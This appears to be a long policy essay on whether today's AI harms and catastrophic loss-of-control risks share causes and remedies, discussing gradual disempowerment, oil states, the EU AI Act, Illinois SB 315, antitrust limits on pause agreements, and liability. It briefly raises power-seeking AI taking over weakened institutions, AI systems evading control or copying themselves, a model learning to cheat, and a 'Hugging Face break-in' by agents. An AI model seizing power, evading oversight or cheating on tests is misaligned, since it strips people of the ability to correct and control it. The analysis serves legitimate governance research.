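Bales thinks a weakened society could let a few people or companies take extreme power, or hand most decisions to competing AI systems. A power-seeking AI system could also take over more easily, because people would be less likely to notice the danger and organise against it. Someone who doubts that AI could overpower today's institutions might therefore still worry that it could overpower weaker ones.

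Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, just as NASA investigates ways a space mission could fail. He deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh AI's benefits. He also notes that one harm can reduce others, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

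Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but severe) that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. His figure is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

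### Whether today's harms feed the process

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, connect present harms with a loss of control more directly than most. An organisation that hands a decision to AI may gain efficiency, while its share of the risk that humanity loses control may be too small for it to worry about, which makes the risk an externality. They also expect more capable systems to give more power to the executives, investors and programmers who already control widely used software.

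Chan and colleagues give fairly good evidence that power is concentrated now, citing figures that show companies, rather than universities, have recently produced most large-scale AI results. But many industries have had a few dominant companies without causing a permanent loss of control. Chan and colleagues give reasons why AI could make the concentration worse, but they don't claim to have shown that it will become permanent. They also stress that handing over power would be a human decision and isn't inevitable.

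The case that discrimination contributes to the process is weaker. Kasirzadeh lists it among AI's social risks and cites the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, but she doesn't make it one of the five main dangers in her scenario for 2040. Bales doesn't include it in his list of harms, though he says the list is incomplete. People whom biased software shuts out of jobs might become poorer and trust the government less, which would add to the unrest Bales describes, but neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales measures this effect.

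The process doesn't require discrimination either. A company that replaced men and women of every ethnic group at the same rate would reduce workers' influence just as much as one that discriminated, and perfectly fair hiring software would not help if there were no jobs to fill.

Present harms may be more useful for seeing what lock-in could look like than for explaining what would cause it. The Dutch parents and the American hospital patients had little power over the organisations that harmed them. If companies and governments stopped needing most people, many more of us would be in that position.

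### What oil states show

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It has one of the highest standards of living in the world, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine explain that it was already a stable democracy with honest and capable officials when it discovered oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies beforehand did not.

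Norway's example shows that a democracy can manage a large unearned income. This should encourage rich democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before AI replaced most workers. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army, courts and tax offices, so its example doesn't show that a democracy would survive if the state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

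We may learn more about what happens when people have no vote by comparing two dictatorships. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists whose work Drago and Laine use, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

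So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them if it fears them. This weakens the claim that lost tax revenue alone would lead to neglect. But it makes automated policing and surveillance more worrying, because they could remove that fear too. Drago and Laine expect this to happen, and doubt that dictatorships with advanced AI would follow Oman's example.

### Whether voters or companies would stop it

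The example of pensioners suggests that people can have political power without working. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians try to please them because they vote. If most of the population lost their jobs, they would form a large majority in favour of taxing AI companies. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong asked what would stop a politician from winning with the complaint that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods".

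I think this is a strong objection to the worst version of the scenario, at least in democracies. Nobody has explained in detail why a majority would keep voting for policies that left it hungry. The best answer is that voters would have to act while elections still decided who governed, and the early stages might not feel like an emergency if wages were rising or state payments were generous. A country might also hesitate to tax AI heavily if it feared falling behind others. Pensioners, moreover, live in states that still rely on younger workers and soldiers.

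Companies' need for customers would not stop them from replacing workers with AI, because no single company can protect its customers' incomes by keeping its own staff. Suppose a supermarket chain employs 10,000 people at $40,000 a year each, and AI could do each person's work for $10,000 a year. Replacing them would save $300 million a year. If each of them had been spending $3,000 a year in its shops, the chain would lose at most $30 million a year in sales. It would therefore replace them, even though it would lose most of its customers if every other employer did the same.

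Supermarkets would then have a good reason to support state payments to everyone, though a company that sold computer chips to data centres might not care. Drago and Laine point out that the owners of AI companies and governments could still spend money on weapons, energy or trips to Mars, so an economy could keep running with fewer ordinary customers. Companies that need those customers have a reason to resist the process, but they might not succeed.

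### Whether aligned AI would help people resist

Several LessWrong readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that its scenario could happen if engineers learned to make AI systems do what their users wanted. They argued that people could ask their AI assistants where society was heading, and that the assistants would warn them, suggest what to do and perhaps help them negotiate an agreement with others, so if people still ended up powerless and miserable, something must have been wrong with the assistants.

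One answer is that people don't always want good advice. An assistant that follows its user's wishes might respect a wish not to hear that a cherished belief is wrong. A more serious difficulty is that good advice to each person can still produce a bad result for everyone. An honest AI adviser could correctly tell the supermarket's managers both that mass unemployment would endanger democracy and that the chain would go bankrupt if it alone kept its workers. AI might help companies write and monitor an agreement to keep their workers, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

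It also matters whose wishes the AI systems follow. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution rather than the citizens or even the ministers. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the scenario compared future leaders to the British king, who decides very little although officials act in his name. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. If people in power usually notice and resist losing it, a gradual and peaceful loss of control is less likely.

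*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario require either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among humans. Shareholders who owned obedient AI systems would presumably collect the profits and decide how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite its early wealth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't explain how the owners of obedient AI systems would lose control to those systems.

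This objection applies less to *The Intelligence Curse*, because Drago and Laine expect humans to keep power at least for a while. A reader of the online version complained that it avoided the subject of extinction risk. The reply was that the case for action doesn't depend on extinction, since lesser catastrophes are bad enough. If a small group ruled permanently with automated police, everyone else would be locked in, though the group's members could still change their minds or fall out with one another.

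In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would by default hand more and more power to AI even if each system served its user faithfully, and that humanity would then be unlikely to survive for long. If he is right, incentives could cause a catastrophe even after engineers had solved the technical problem, and this would be the best support yet for the strong form of the common-cause claim. The critics think incentives alone would lead to rule by a few people, and that AI would take control only if there were also a technical failure.

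## Whether one remedy works for both

If the same incentives caused both near-term harm and catastrophic risk, a law that changed those incentives should reduce both. But lawmakers have mostly written separate rules for the two dangers and applied them to different organisations. Competition law is a harder case, because a measure that weakens powerful companies might speed up a race among them.

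A remedy can also work for both dangers even if they have different causes, just as a smoke alarm helps whether a faulty toaster or an arsonist started the fire. Remedies that work by changing what people stand to gain or lose are the most relevant to the claim that the two dangers share a cause.

### Brauner and Chan's four remedies

Brauner and Chan proposed addressing both dangers with public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety.

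They argue that companies can decide for everyone which risks are acceptable because they control computing power and data. Monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, and why, would help a government find a company training a dangerous model, since frontier models need enormous data centres. But it would miss most present harms. Robodebt needed little more than division by 26, and El and Zou trained their sales models in an hour or two on one chip. Oversight of data could do more about present harms, because the bias in the hospital software, for example, came from data on medical bills. So overseeing computing power and overseeing data would mostly address different dangers.

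Independent audits are more likely to work for both. Brauner and Chan point out that auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they think auditors could also catch AI systems that evade human control or copy themselves. An audit can reveal a fault whether greed or ignorance caused it. But auditing for today's harms takes different skills and access from auditing for catastrophic risk. Imana and colleagues could test Meta from outside by buying pairs of advertisements, whereas someone checking whether a frontier model learned to cheat needs to see how the company trained it. Auditors can also choose the wrong test, such as checking the hospital software only for accuracy.

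Human oversight has a poor record. Doctors corrected little of the hospital software's bias, and Dutch officials examined files by hand without knowing why the model had picked them. More capable systems would make supervision harder. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A supervisor who read one every 30 seconds would need over 580 hours to read them all. Brauner and Chan also want to avoid some uses entirely, such as lethal autonomous weapons. A ban doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing errors, but armies that fear their rivals have little reason to accept one.

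They want companies to shift spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society. They also want much more public funding for researchers outside the industry, because a company's safety budget can change with market conditions. Outside researchers found the error in the hospital software, so such work can clearly help with present harms. But it does more to fill gaps in knowledge than to change incentives, and a grant to look for hidden aims in frontier models would not help a patient who was passed over because of a cost forecast.

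### Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It covers both dangers in one statute, but with separate duties for different organisations.

Its rules for *high-risk uses* cover software that targets job advertisements, decides who receives or must repay welfare benefits, or sets prices for health insurance. The maker must check the training data for bias, keep records, and design the system so a person can oversee it. The employer or welfare office that uses the system has duties too, such as assigning competent people to supervise it.

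The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that train models such as GPT-4o. Makers of the most powerful models must test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

The Act's rules for the two kinds of harm overlap somewhat. Its definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so a powerful model that discriminated against millions of people could fall under the rules for general-purpose models. But the Act also has gaps. It exempts military systems, so it doesn't restrain a race between armies. And Amsterdam's welfare model failed even though the city had already done much of what the rules for high-risk uses require, including testing for bias and leaving decisions to people.

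For large companies, the maximum fine for breaking either set of rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act therefore gives companies a similar reason to obey both. But lawmakers have to attach a fine to particular conduct, such as failing to check training data or failing to report an incident, so a company can avoid fines under one set of rules without changing how it handles the other.

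In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned. For the 16 months until December 2027, the maker of a frontier model can be fined for neglecting systemic risks, while the maker of a biased hiring tool is subject only to older laws, such as those against discrimination.

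Researchers could use this gap to test the common-cause claim. Some companies that train frontier models may also sell hiring tools. If the new fines make those companies more careful in general, their hiring tools should improve more than hiring tools from companies that train no frontier models. If only their frontier models become safer, each danger probably needs its own penalty.

### Audits in Illinois

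American states have also written separate laws. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to set safety rules for large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law, SB 315, requires developers to publish their safety practices and report significant incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike the California and New York laws, it also requires an annual independent audit.

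The audits start in January 2028. The auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says they will assess whether developers comply with the law, which concerns "catastrophic risks". Such an audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its published safety plan, but it may be less useful when a company faithfully follows a weak one.

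The state can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In the earlier testing example, one round of safety tests cost $100 million, so a company that considered only the penalty would pay it rather than run another round. Under the EU Act, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. The Illinois audits may matter more than the penalties if bad results become public and frighten customers, investors or insurers.

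SB 315 makes developers responsible for preventing catastrophe, and it doesn't help a job applicant rejected by biased software. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

Proposals for a federal law follow a similar pattern. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, all aimed at frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace. A broader bipartisan draft in Congress would require independent safety audits and make companies report when AI is a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Because safety audits don't protect jobs, this draft also needs a separate duty for each problem. It would override state laws on model development, possibly including SB 315,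 for three years.

### Competition law and an agreed slowdown

People who worry about market power want AI companies to have more rivals and fewer private agreements, while those who worry about a race want the companies to agree on a slower pace.

More competition would do little for some people whom AI harms today. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Google to make it easier for publishers to switch from its advertising tools, but declined to make it sell its ad exchange, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Publishers may get a better deal as a result, but neither the order nor a sale would help a woman who never sees a job advertisement.

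Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreed slowdown faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn some kinds outright, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to supply less are a standard example. If the only two bakeries in a town agreed to bake fewer loaves, a court would not consider whether the townspeople would be better off eating less bread. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models could look much like this kind of agreement.

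Felstead considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models.
3. Developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
4. Work resumes once the models meet set safety standards.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If they sign a contract with one another, a court might condemn it outright. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who would order the pauses, would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A pause works best if companies must notify one another, prove that they have stopped and pay for cheating, but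 those terms would also prove that an agreement existed.

Even a court that weighed harms and benefits might not count safety as a benefit. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and triple damages.

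On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that company leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing his proposals, and that the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down.

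Public praise for an essay is very different from a contract, and the subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything. The Legal 500 reports that in a separate case about Google's search agreements, a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available.

### A proposed exemption

By October 2026 AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Two senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, had introduced a bill in July that would create one. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the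 training, testing or release of AI. An agreement to delay would have to meet three conditions:

- The companies tell the Justice Department in writing beforehand what the risk is and what they plan to restrict.
- Reducing that risk is essentially their only purpose.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that purpose and their good faith.

The government could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger overall, for example by letting a careless company take the lead.

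The companies would only have to give notice, not get permission. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn about an agreement to slow down. The bill states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it has no such statement for agreements to delay. The main safeguard for those agreements is the requirement that their purpose be safety, but a company that profits from a delay can still claim to have acted for safety.

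The bill covers the risk that AI helps someone build weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, escapes human control or improves itself dangerously, as well as theft and misuse by hostile states. It doesn't cover discrimination, so the exemption would not protect five companies that agreed to hold back a hiring tool until they had removed its bias.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's top lobbyist,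 Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

Lehane is probably right about discussions. In 2014 US authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this doesn't necessarily settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

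Most experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

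### Whether the two aims can be reconciled

Congress could avoid much of the conflict by requiring every frontier company to slow down. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring. They could still compete on price and quality, but none would gain time by skipping required tests, as is the case with drug trials. People who worry about market power could then push for more competitors with less fear of speeding up a race.

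The two groups would still disagree about who should pay for the tests. If the law required a $50 million audit, it would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Illinois does by regulating only large ones. This would protect newcomers, but a small company might then train a dangerous model without an audit. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China, so it would affect only part of the race.

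The order of reforms also matters. Breaking up the largest companies before the government has enforceable safety rules could intensify the race. Extra rivals would be less dangerous if the rules were already in place.

### Liability and insurance

Liability comes closest to the single remedy that the common-cause claim calls for, because it makes whoever causes harm pay for it and lawmakers don't have to list every harm in advance. Mondaq reports that former FTC chair Lina Khan thinks existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous or defective AI products.

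Liability works if victims know what happened and can sue, and if the company can pay. Say a company sells hiring software that wrongly rejects 10,000 people, each of whom loses $1,000, and a $2 million test would have found the fault. If everyone sues successfully, the company loses $10 million, so the test is worth its cost. If only one in ten finds out and sues, the company loses $1 million and has no financial reason to test. A court that tripled the damages would raise the loss to $3 million and restore the incentive to test.

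The remedy is weaker against governments. Australia's settlement over Robodebt came out of public funds, not from the ministers who had promised savings.

A company can pay for a catastrophe only up to the limit of its wealth. In the earlier testing example, the disaster would bankrupt the company whether or not anyone sued, so liability would give it no further reason to test.

Compulsory insurance could help with disasters that people survive. If this company had to insure against $500 billion of damage to others, at a premium equal to the expected payout, each round of testing would halve both the risk and the premium. The company would then buy six rounds instead of two, though ten would be best for the world.

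This would work only if the insurer could estimate the risk and see how much testing had reduced it. Car insurers can estimate risk from records of millions of crashes, but there are no comparable records of AI disasters. A single $500 billion policy would also tie up a large part of the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Governments could cover some of the loss, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk and the premium would no longer reflect all of it.

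Insurance gives no protection against extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would never have to pay and would have no reason to charge a company for adding to the risk.

Governments can also change liability for large disasters without changing it for smaller harms. ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026) described an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect AI companies from lawsuits over major incidents involving deaths, serious injuries or extensive property damage. Under such a law, a company might have to pay for a small accident but not for a very large one. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

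In October 2026 a White House task force began considering how liability laws could hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC was also investigating several companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Laws against deceptive practices could apply both to a company whose chatbot misleads customers and to a frontier company that misrepresents its safety precautions, but they could help prevent a catastrophe only if a regulator caught the misrepresentation beforehand.

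The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies extra after accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and for every thousand accidents like it there would be one disaster costing $1 trillion. The company would pay the ordinary $10 million in damages plus about $1 billion, a thousandth of the disaster's cost. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify for such a charge. Amodei says it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he regards it as a warning of something far worse.

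A court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and the company would hire experts to dispute the estimate. The method also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first.
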